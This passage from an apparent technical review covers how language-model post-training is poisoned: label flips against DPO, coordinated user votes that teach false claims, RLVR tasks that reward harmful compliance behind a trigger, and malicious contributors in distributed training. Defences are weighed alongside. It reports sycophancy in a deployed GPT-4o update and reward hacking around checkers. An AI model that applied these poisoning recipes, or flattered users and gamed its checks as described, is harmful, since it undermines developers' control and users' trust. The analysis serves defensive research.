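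In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study attackers who want the model to learn a target policy and can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. They analyse DPO for log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of features describes each response and training adjusts only the weights of these features.

For such policies, a flip changes the gradient by the same vector throughout training, as it changed the gradient by 1 at every lead in the earlier example. The vector is β times the difference between the two responses' features, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. Let g† be the gradient of the honest loss at the target policy, which measures how strongly the honest labels push the model away from that policy. The attacker needs flips whose vectors add up to −g†.

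Each feature list has a length of at most 1, so a single flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. This gives a minimum number of flips:

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

If g† has length 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. A small β doesn't necessarily protect the model, because the honest labels' contribution to g† also shrinks with β. In Pathmanathan's experiments, a smaller β made poisoning more effective, since the model could move further from its reference model.

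The direction of the vectors matters too. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g†‖² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the length of the longest flip vector and μ, between 0 and 1, is the greatest similarity in direction between any two of them. With B = 1 and 100 flips, the total shift is at most 10 if all the vectors are at right angles, but it can reach 100 if they all point the same way. A dataset with many similar comparisons may therefore be easier to attack. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist, and finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general.

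The researchers tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. To compare them directly, they flipped 7 of 50 labels, used the resulting policy as the target, and checked whether the methods could find the flips. Both found all seven, one in 0.69 seconds and the other in 0.00014 seconds. The attacked policy was 0.224 away from the clean policy, measured as the total difference in probabilities. This is about 19 times the distance of 0.012 from the target that they report for the attacks on this dataset.

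This test shows that an attacker can quickly find suitable flips when they exist. It doesn't show how few flips would make a chatbot harmful, because the researchers built each target from flips they had already made, and 7 of 50 is 14% of the data. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so the guarantees no longer hold. The same calculation works for a reward model with fixed features, but the policy still has to learn from it.

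Attackers can also flip fewer labels because different sets of false labels can produce the same reward model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace an existing attack with one that needs fewer flips. The original attack flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. The new method cut the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000, but on the larger dataset the new attack also lengthened the answers less. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training pairs.

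### Filtering and robust losses

Harmful text is a poor sign of poisoning, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse them. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore tried three filters that look for unusual training examples instead. They poisoned 5% of the data, and none of the filters worked reliably:

- Poisoned pairs did not stand out in the model's internal representations.
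- Grouping pairs by their gradients produced a few mostly poisoned groups, but these contained only one to five pairs each.
- Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the carefully selected flips but did poorly against random ones.

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version of DPO for labels that are wrong with a known probability ε:

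L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, the loss was 0.313 for the correct label and 1.313 for the flipped one. With ε = 0.1, the formula changes these to 0.188 and 1.438. If one label in ten is false, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313, the same as the loss on clean data. At ε = 0.5, the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

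The correction works for random mistakes but not for a backdoor. If an attacker flips every label on triggered prompts and none elsewhere, the average error rate may be 0.5%, but the rate among triggered prompts is 100%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates how likely each pair is to be flipped. With enough data, training with its loss produces the same model as training on clean labels, but only if its assumptions about how labels are flipped are correct. An attacker can choose flips that violate those assumptions.

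Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, make no assumption about which labels are false. Their defence removes the K pairs whose flips would change the gradient most, whether or not anyone has flipped them. The developer can identify these pairs from the suspect data, because flipping a label reverses the direction of the pair's vector but keeps its length. They also prove an upper limit on the remaining error for any attack with at most K flips, again for log-linear policies.

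They tested the defence on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, the policy's divergence from a clean policy fell from 0.155 without the defence to 0.018 with it. This is the best case for the defence, because the defence removes the pairs that such an attacker prefers. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130, and removing pairs as well reduced it only to 0.118. The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the developer discards useful data. When attacks were small, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

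### Several annotators

In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the responses to it. They suggest giving these jobs to different people. An honest judge would then correctly label the responses to the attacker's triggered prompts, which would train the reward model to score refusals higher even when the trigger is present.

Developers can also ask several people to judge each pair and use the majority view. If 5% of annotators are dishonest and the developer picks five at random for each pair, dishonest annotators form a majority on only about 0.12% of pairs. Voting protects less than this figure suggests, because honest annotators often disagree, and one or two false votes can then decide the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated five-person votes on whether responses were harmful. Drawing voters only from the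 more consistent annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the majority view for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it for 11. If the result can depend on which honest annotators vote, a few dishonest annotators can change it too.

The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the votes. Kusaka and colleagues simulated a developer who trains on every individual label instead of the majority view. The attacker had to falsify about the same share of labels regardless of the number of annotators per pair, although more annotators meant more false votes in total.

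A majority vote on each pair also ignores how the same annotators voted on other pairs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) estimates each annotator's accuracy from their votes across many pairs, and describes this method as robust to groups of malicious users. But an attacker who mislabels only a few prompts containing a trigger and labels the rest honestly would still look accurate.

It is hard to tell how many developers take such precautions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers select annotators, check their work and combine their judgments in very different ways, and often don't explain their choices. Developers have even less control when the feedback comes from ordinary users, who usually both write the prompt and judge the response.

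## Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on these votes. A dishonest user has less power than a paid annotator who falsifies comparisons. The user can choose the prompt and the vote, but the model writes every response.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show that this limited access can be enough to change a model. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between an honest answer and a false one. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the honest one. After training on these votes, the model is more likely to favour the false answer when someone asks about the subject normally.

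### From a chance output to a habit

DPO needs pairs of responses, but a thumbs-up concerns only one. Hillel and colleagues therefore mainly used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single votes. Its loss for a response y to a prompt x is

L = 1 − σ( f β [r − z₀] ), where r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ and β have the same roles as in DPO. r measures how much more likely the response is than under the reference model, and z₀ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have moved overall. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

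The attacker wants a prompt that makes the model give the false answer often but not always. If the model never gives that answer, the attacker has nothing to upvote, and if it always does, an upvote can't make the answer any more likely.

Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the honest one otherwise. The attacker gets to upvote the false answer in a share p of attempts. Each upvote moves the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so the average effect per prompt is proportional to

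p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Downvoting the honest answer doubles the effect at every value of p. (Hillel and colleagues also point out that r is near zero for their prompts. But r starts at zero for every response if the reference model is a copy of the starting model, so this doesn't explain why some prompts work better than others.)

The models often complied with the request. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr, a model of the same size, included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text.

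The attacker still needs the model to give the false answer to ordinary questions, not only to this odd request. In a second version of the attack, the prompt also includes an ordinary question, so that the model associates the false answer with it.

### What the votes changed

The main experiments trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a true statement and a false one about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after the basic attack and 65% when the attacker's prompts included the question.

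Hillel and colleagues also tried to spread false financial news and to make the model write insecure code. The code worked but didn't check whether a website's security certificate was genuine. The table compares these attacks with one in which the attacker could write the training examples directly.

| Attack | Multiple-choice tests | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, attacker writes the examples | 97% | 93% |
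| Invented facts, votes only | 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news, votes only | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code, votes only | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question about facts or news had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% is a large change, but it only made the model undecided. The 65% and 80.7% results are better evidence of a real preference for the false option.

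The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only such tests would probably miss the attack.

In the false-news test, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as others have found for pretraining. With 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while most honest votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. They tested at most 100 clean examples per poisoned one, and a popular chatbot could collect far more honest votes for each false one.

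### What the votes did not change

The invented facts rarely appeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% poisoned, and the model kept giving its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half the votes a developer trains on.

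The 93% success rate with directly written examples shows that KTO can teach a model new facts. The voting attacker lacks a way to make the model apply what it learned from the random-choice prompt to a plain question. Hillel and colleagues expect that more votes would solve this, but their only evidence is the 16% result. Insecure code was easier, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely than the safe version.

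The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The model chose the invented fact in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 51% or 65%. (Their wording could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points, which would still be a far smaller effect.)

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a test where 10% of the DPO pairs favoured unrequested criticism of AI. The model learned the preference but only partly followed it in the answers it wrote. This may be because DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another, and the model can achieve this by making the rejected response less likely without making the chosen one common.

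DPO was easy to poison in the experiments with falsified comparisons, but those attackers' triggers also appeared in the test prompts. Hillel's test questions did not include the random-choice request, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of prompt.

The experiment also did not reproduce a live service, where a model could keep learning from new votes by trial and error. A script paired the prompts with prepared responses and assigned the votes in advance, and the model trained on this fixed batch one to three times. With continuous training, the attacker could upvote the false answer as soon as it began to appear in reply to ordinary questions, but other users could also vote it down. The experiment did not test which effect would be stronger.

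Some products already train their models continuously in this way. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns users' interactions into rewards and can produce a new version of its model every five hours. Each round starts with billions of tokens of user data, which may dilute an attacker's contribution. Hillel and colleagues did not test the safeguards of any commercial service.

### Honest votes in deployed models

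User votes have helped change a deployed model in an unwanted way, even without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

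According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the reward based on votes is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the votes count half as much as the main reward, both answers score 1.05. If the votes count for more, training favours the flattering one.

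The votes were not the only possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and in its early assessment OpenAI said each change may have contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also relied partly on user votes when it tested the update before release. Votes and other measures from a small group of users were favourable, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. If an attacker's votes can influence both the training and the test, a good test result is weaker evidence that the training went well.

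The episode shows that votes can affect a model used by hundreds of millions of people. But the preference for agreeable answers came from many honest users, so the episode isn't evidence that a few accounts could plant a particular claim.

Meta had a similar problem with heart reactions to its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

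Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so each heart can have more influence than the traffic suggests. Han and colleagues' training set contained 100,000 hearts, so an attacker would need about 1,000 false ones to make up 1%. They knew that some feedback was adversarial but did no major filtering, and relied on the safety reward to limit the damage. That reward may catch dangerous answers but might miss a false claim that looks harmless.

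Another team at Meta gave votes a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model trained on thumbs-up votes favoured long answers and flattery. The team used the model's scores only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, while preferences from trained annotators supplied the main reward.

### Limiting what one user can do

Websites that rank chatbots by public vote have a related problem, although their votes produce a league table and don't directly train a model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates what an attack on such a site costs. For N votes and a limit of m votes per account, the cost is

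(N / m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per vote + cost of identifying the models

The last term doesn't apply to someone who votes on a single chatbot, because they already know which model they are using. With a limit of 10 votes per account, Hillel's 200 poisoned examples would take 20 accounts. Those are easy to get if accounts are free, but harder if each needs its own phone number.

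Size may protect a larger service less than it protects a leaderboard. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. But honest users of a leaderboard vote on the same models as the attacker, whereas hardly anyone else will vote on answers about an animal the attacker has invented.

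Developers can also give less weight to suspicious accounts. The 2025 leaderboard study compares each account's votes with those of honest users and flags patterns that would be very unlikely by chance. Its simulated attackers avoided detection by voting in line with the public rankings whenever their target model wasn't involved. Such comparisons are harder with chatbot feedback, because users write their own prompts and a response may have no other votes. A developer could still look for accounts that repeatedly upvote one obscure claim, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that manipulation is hard to detect when attackers spread it over many users.

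One proposal for stopping one kind of prompt from dominating a leaderboard is to group similar prompts and give every group equal weight. Using the same weighting in training could help an attacker. Suppose 10,000 honest votes fall into 19 groups and 100 false votes form a twentieth. Equal weights would raise the attacker's influence from about 1% to 5%. Setting a maximum share for each group instead would avoid this.

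Nie and colleagues use such a maximum when they select conversations for training, with no character supplying more than 3% of them. They also remove very similar prompts, which could eliminate many copies of an attacker's request. But Hillel's attacker can reword the request, and a mixture of wordings worked slightly better than a single one in open-ended tests.

A more direct defence is to ignore votes when the user has told the model what to say. In the attacks with invented facts and false news, the prompt already contains the false statement, so a filter could measure how much of the response came from the prompt. The filter would also discard votes on legitimate requests, such as correcting a paragraph, but the model could still answer these requests. The insecure-code attack would be harder to catch, because the prompt names one setting and the model writes the rest of the program.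 Hillel and colleagues did not test any filters.

Trained annotators could check a sample of upvoted responses before the model trains on them. They would have to judge whether the claim is true or the code is safe, not just whether the response did what the user asked, because a model that is asked to choose at random between statements and picks a false one has still followed its instructions.

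## Poisoned tasks with automatically checked answers

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that when a program checks the answers, an attacker has no preference labels to falsify, because the developer needs neither annotators nor users' votes. Others make broader claims for RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists only one way it can fail, which is that the model finds incorrect solutions that pass the check. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

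These arguments are about the score, but an attacker can also manipulate the tasks. An attacker can write a task that the model can answer correctly only by also doing something unwanted. The checker still works as intended, because the answer is correct. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to plant a backdoor that makes a language model comply with harmful requests. Their attacker adds tasks to the training set without changing the checker or the training program.

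### How a poisoned task works

Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request. The task's wording contains the trigger and leads a model to stop without solving the problem if it refuses the request. The checker then finds no answer and gives a reward of 0. A model that complies answers both parts and gets a reward of 1 if its solution to the problem is correct. The checker checks only the final answer, so the harmful text doesn't affect the reward.

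GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. Guo and colleagues used groups of eight attempts, for which the usual formula gives the following values.

| Attempts that comply and solve the problem | Advantage of each of these | Advantage of each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces the first harmful answer in a group of refusals. Once compliance is common, it strongly discourages the remaining refusals. A refusal earns a reward of 0, and the penalty comes from comparing it with the rest of the group, although Guo and colleagues describe the reward itself as negative.

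If the model refuses in all eight attempts, it learns nothing, so the attack works only if the model already complies occasionally. Safety training makes harmful answers rare but often doesn't eliminate them, and Guo and colleagues found more of them when they sampled more often. If the model complies and solves the problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one such attempt. With 200 poisoned tasks and five passes through the data, the model produces 1,000 groups. About 77 of them would contain a harmful success even if the model never changed, and each success makes the next one more likely.

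An attacker usually doesn't know which model the developer will train, so Guo and colleagues tested candidate tasks on Llama 3 models of several sizes. They counted an attempt as a success only if it was both harmful and correct, and kept the 200 tasks whose results varied most from one attempt to the next. Like the voting attack, this attack works best when the model complies about half the time.

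This selection was essential. With it, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B produced harmful answers to an average of 65% of requests on three benchmarks. When the researchers no longer selected for variation, the average fell to 48%. When they no longer checked that the trial attempts were harmful and correct, it fell to 23%, the same as the original model's average with the trigger text. The attack therefore needs tasks on which models sometimes comply, not just tasks with the same general design.

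The attack also depends on the model leaving the problem unsolved when it refuses. A response that solved the problem and then declined the request would earn the same full reward as a harmful one, because the checker can't distinguish the two. If the model often did this, the task would no longer train it to comply.

### What 200 tasks changed

Guo and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned tasks into each of three training sets, which contained about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. Poisoned tasks therefore made up between 1.5% and 2.4% of each set. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the models trained on mathematics, the table shows the attack success rate with the trigger present and the accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

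| Model | Success rate before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
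| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Training on clean tasks hardly changed how the models responded to the trigger, so the poisoned tasks must have caused the rise. The models became as good at mathematics as they would have without the poison. Results for science and programming were similar.

Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, so a user who tries the trigger once would succeed less often than the reported rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which suggests that a single try works about a third of the time.

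The abstract's claim that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73% doesn't follow from these results either. Across all five models and three subjects, the average success rate rose 55 percentage points, from 13.9% to 69.0%. The share of requests with no harmful response fell from 86.1% to 31.0%, a drop of 64%.

Without the trigger, the backdoored models looked normal. Guo and colleagues measured the share of safe answers on two standard test sets. For Llama3-8B, this share fell from 27.6% to 22.6% after clean mathematics training and to 22.1% after poisoned training, so poisoning added only 0.5 percentage points to the decline. These scores are oddly low for models that refuse most harmful requests, and are more useful for comparing models than for judging how safe each one is.

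As with users' votes, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Qwen2.5-7B reached a success rate of 66.5% after training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone and 67.1% after also training on the 8,000 clean ones. The clean tasks probably made little difference because none of them contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn from them to refuse when the trigger is present.

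The backdoor also worked on requests unlike those in training. On two benchmarks of harmful tool use and harmful code, Guo and colleagues report a 2.83-fold increase in the success rate. They also tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that longer reasoning did not help it reject the trigger. After poisoned mathematics training, the success rate was 83% for short chains of reasoning and 87% for the longest, a difference too small to show that longer reasoning makes the attack stronger.

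How much a backdoor helps an attacker depends on how easily they could get harmful answers without one. On the original Qwen2.5-7B, a published method that rewrites requests to make them more persuasive succeeded on an average of 74% of requests, while the trigger alone averaged 65% on the backdoored model. Combining the trigger with the rewritten requests raised the average to 86%. A backdoor would help an attacker more in a model that resists such methods, but if the model hardly ever complied, the attack would also have fewer harmful answers to reinforce. The experiments did not include any of the much larger models that leading companies deploy, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

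### Why a better checker would not help

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless version of the same effect. They trained small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first almost all correct answers earned nothing. A Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese and went on to learn the arithmetic. An OLMo model instead earned the reward by repeating English words until the language detector no longer recognised its answer as English.

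The checker imposed the condition here, but in Guo's attack the task imposes it. In both, the model learns to do whatever is required to be rewarded for a correct answer, including things unrelated to the problem.

Egashira and colleagues also measured which habits training strengthens. For a pattern t, such as a phrase, they define the conditional advantage

C(t) = average true advantage of the attempts that contain t

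where "true" means that a perfect checker has scored the attempts. Patterns that were rare at first became more common if C(t) was positive, because the model learned them along with correct answers. Rare patterns with a negative value faded away. In the poisoned group with one harmful success, compliance has a conditional advantage of +2.65, the highest possible value for a group of eight. A perfect checker would therefore strengthen it.

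In another test, the researchers used a faulty checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word, and at regular intervals they replaced this checker with a perfect one. The model's arithmetic often recovered, but in most cases it kept using the word, because it had learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Harmful compliance can persist in the same way, since it doesn't prevent the model from solving the problem.

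### Wrong answers and weak tests

Someone who supplies tasks can also tamper with the stored answers or the test cases. Wrong answers do less damage than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned from mathematics problems with the rewards reversed on 40% of them. It reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another experiment, researchers replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. The average drop was 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

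Errors that the model can learn to exploit are far more harmful. When Egashira's checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy on the arithmetic task ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model learned to write what looked like a program and then make up its output. When the checker accepted the word "Certainly" instead, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, because the model could add this word and still do the sum. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. An attacker would therefore do better to plant one weakness that the model can find than many random mistakes.

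These experiments used checkers that were faulty throughout training, so they don't show what a few deliberately weakened tasks would do. A developer who found a planted weakness could easily mistake it for an ordinary bug, because accidental weaknesses are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks open to cheating.

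Stricter checking helps against this kind of poisoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports on models that had to work out a logical rule from examples. When the checker tested only whether the output gave the right result for each example, the models stopped looking for rules. This shortcut disappeared when the checker also required the output to work on logically equivalent versions of the task.

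### Screening the tasks

Guo's tasks should be easier to find than poisoned preference data, because a set of mathematics problems would not normally contain harmful requests. A filter for harmful text could flag most of the poisoned tasks before training. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their lengthy trigger instructions, even when disguised, are easier to detect than a single word.

The paper tests four defences, all of which are applied to the finished model. Two add protective text to the prompt, one compares each generated word with the predictions of a second model, and one retrains the model on a small set of clean examples. On Qwen2.5-3B, these lowered the attack's success rate from about 69% to between 56.5% and 61.5%. The paper doesn't test a filter on the training tasks, so its results are of little use in judging how well the attack would work against a developer who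 inspects the data first.

Whether an attacker can insert tasks depends on where the developer gets them. Barber and Denain describe the market for tasks and environments as largely hidden from outsiders. *Backdoors in RLVR* assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset for others to download, and some developers use public data. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists code from GitHub, public task collections and licensed data vendors among its sources.

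Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each programming task four times, and an auditing agent reads the attempts to find correct solutions that failed or wrong ones that passed. Another agent then searches the environments for ways to cheat, and the developers fix what it finds until it can no longer cheat. This screening looks for rewards that don't match the quality of the solution, but the rewards in Guo's tasks do match, because correct solutions pass and missing ones fail. An auditor that reads the whole attempt might notice the harmful text, but only if its instructions cover more than cheating.

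Automated reviewers can also miss malicious code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a test in which a language model identified malicious software patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

### Checking the whole attempt

A developer who tests the finished model has to guess the trigger. The backdoor is visible in the training records without it, because the model has to write harmful answers during training to earn the reward for them. Guo's mathematics run produced about 328,000 attempts, of which 8,000 were at poisoned tasks. A random sample of 1,000 attempts would include about 24 of these, and the share containing harmful text would grow as training went on. The developer could use a language model to check the attempts for harmful text, just as the attacker already does when choosing the tasks.

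Some developers already check attempts in this way to catch cheating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions in 147 environments. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* also recommends that developers audit how models use tools during training.

What the developer does with a bad attempt affects what the model learns. Xiaomi sets the reward of confirmed cheating attempts to zero and then recalculates the group's average. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for coding and other computer tasks, describes removing such attempts from training instead. Suppose that in a group of eight, one attempt complies with the harmful request and solves the problem, one solves the problem but declines the request, and six refuse without solving the problem. The advantages are then as follows.

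| Treatment of the harmful attempt | Solves and complies | Solves and declines | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward set to zero | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Attempt removed | – | +2.45 | −0.41 |

Without a check for harmful attempts, the model learns to comply with the harmful request as much as it learns to decline it. Removing the harmful attempt keeps the model from learning to comply, and setting its reward to zero also teaches the model not to comply. Either way, the model learns to solve the problem and decline the request, so a task meant to weaken its refusals trains it to behave well instead.

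This works only if the check finds nearly all the harmful attempts. Suppose four of the eight attempts comply and solve the problem, and the other four refuse. If the check sets the rewards of three harmful attempts to zero but misses the fourth, the advantage of the missed attempt rises from +1.00 to +2.65, because it is the only attempt in the group that still earns a reward. If the check tends to miss the same kind of harmful answer, training will favour that kind.

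## Attempts generated by other people's machines

A poisoned task works only if the model sometimes shows the unwanted behaviour by itself. An attacker who runs one of the machines that generate the attempts doesn't have to wait for this, because they can write an attempt that contains the behaviour.

### Why the work is easy to share

Generating attempts takes most of the computing power in this kind of training. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) cites one project in which it took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model. Many computers can generate attempts at the same time, and the attempts contain little data. In Blagoev's experiments, a round of training used 384 attempts of at most 1,024 tokens each, or roughly 1.5 megabytes of text. Computers that update a model together usually exchange gradients, which contain a number for every parameter and take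 up 128 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters.

If each participant scores every attempt and updates its own copy of the model, as in Blagoev's set-up, participants need to exchange only text. Many projects instead have a central trainer, which must send out the new model after each update. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite a project in which sending the model took an average of 14 minutes per round. They found that an update changes only about 1% of the values the other machines use, so sending only the changed values cuts the traffic more than 100-fold.

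Participants who hold part of the model can attack it without supplying any text. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker a quarter of a small model's layers during supervised fine-tuning. The attacker added prepared changes to those layers, and the finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests that contained a trigger. After further safety training, it still answered about 60% of them.

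### Sharing tasks or sharing attempts

Blagoev's rounds had 32 tasks, 12 attempts per task and four participants, so each participant contributed 96 attempts. Participants can divide this work in two ways. In "vertical" sharing, each participant picks eight tasks and makes all 12 attempts at each. In "horizontal" sharing, each participant makes three attempts at each of the 32 tasks.

Vertical sharing lets a dishonest participant choose the tasks and write the whole group of attempts, including the failures that a success is scored against. With horizontal sharing, they control only their own three attempts, which are scored against nine honest ones, but they can put unwanted content into every group.

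*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which thousands of participants each trained their own model and could learn from attempts that others had shared. A shared attempt came with its task, the correct answer and instructions for checking it. A dishonest participant could therefore manipulate the task as well as the attempt, for example by sending a wrong answer in place of the correct one.

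A project can prevent participants from choosing their tasks. For *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts from volunteers' machines. A fixed formula assigned tasks based on the participant's address, the training step and the number of attempts already submitted, and the trainer could repeat the calculation to check the assignment. This was meant to stop participants from picking easy tasks, but it also stops an attacker from picking tasks that suit an attack.

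### How a correct answer carries unwanted content

In the attack that Blagoev and colleagues describe, each malicious attempt ends with the correct answer, so it earns the full reward. The unwanted content is in the reasoning or the code, which the scoring program doesn't check. The attacker can get the correct answers from the dataset, the internet or a model that can already solve the tasks.

Suppose the three attempts from a dishonest participant are correct and the nine honest ones fail. As in the earlier example with one success in four, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73. The failed attempts don't contain the unwanted phrase, so no negative advantage offsets the phrase's positive one.

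An unexpected phrase also gets a stronger push than the rest of the solution. When a model treats an attempt as its own, the update raises the score of each token in proportion to

A × (1 − p)

where A is the advantage and p is the probability the model already gave the token. A predictable token with a probability of 95% gets 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.09. The first word of an irrelevant phrase, with a probability of 0.1%, gets 1.73.

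The attacker must also decide how many poisoned attempts to put in a group. Adding more reinforces the content more often, but gives each poisoned attempt a smaller advantage. Blagoev and colleagues measure the combined effect by multiplying the advantage by q, the poisoned share of the group. If every poisoned attempt succeeds and every other attempt fails, the product equals √(q(1 − q)).

| Poisoned attempts | Advantage of each | Combined effect |
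|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | +3.32 | 0.28 |
| 3 of 12 | +1.73 | 0.43 |
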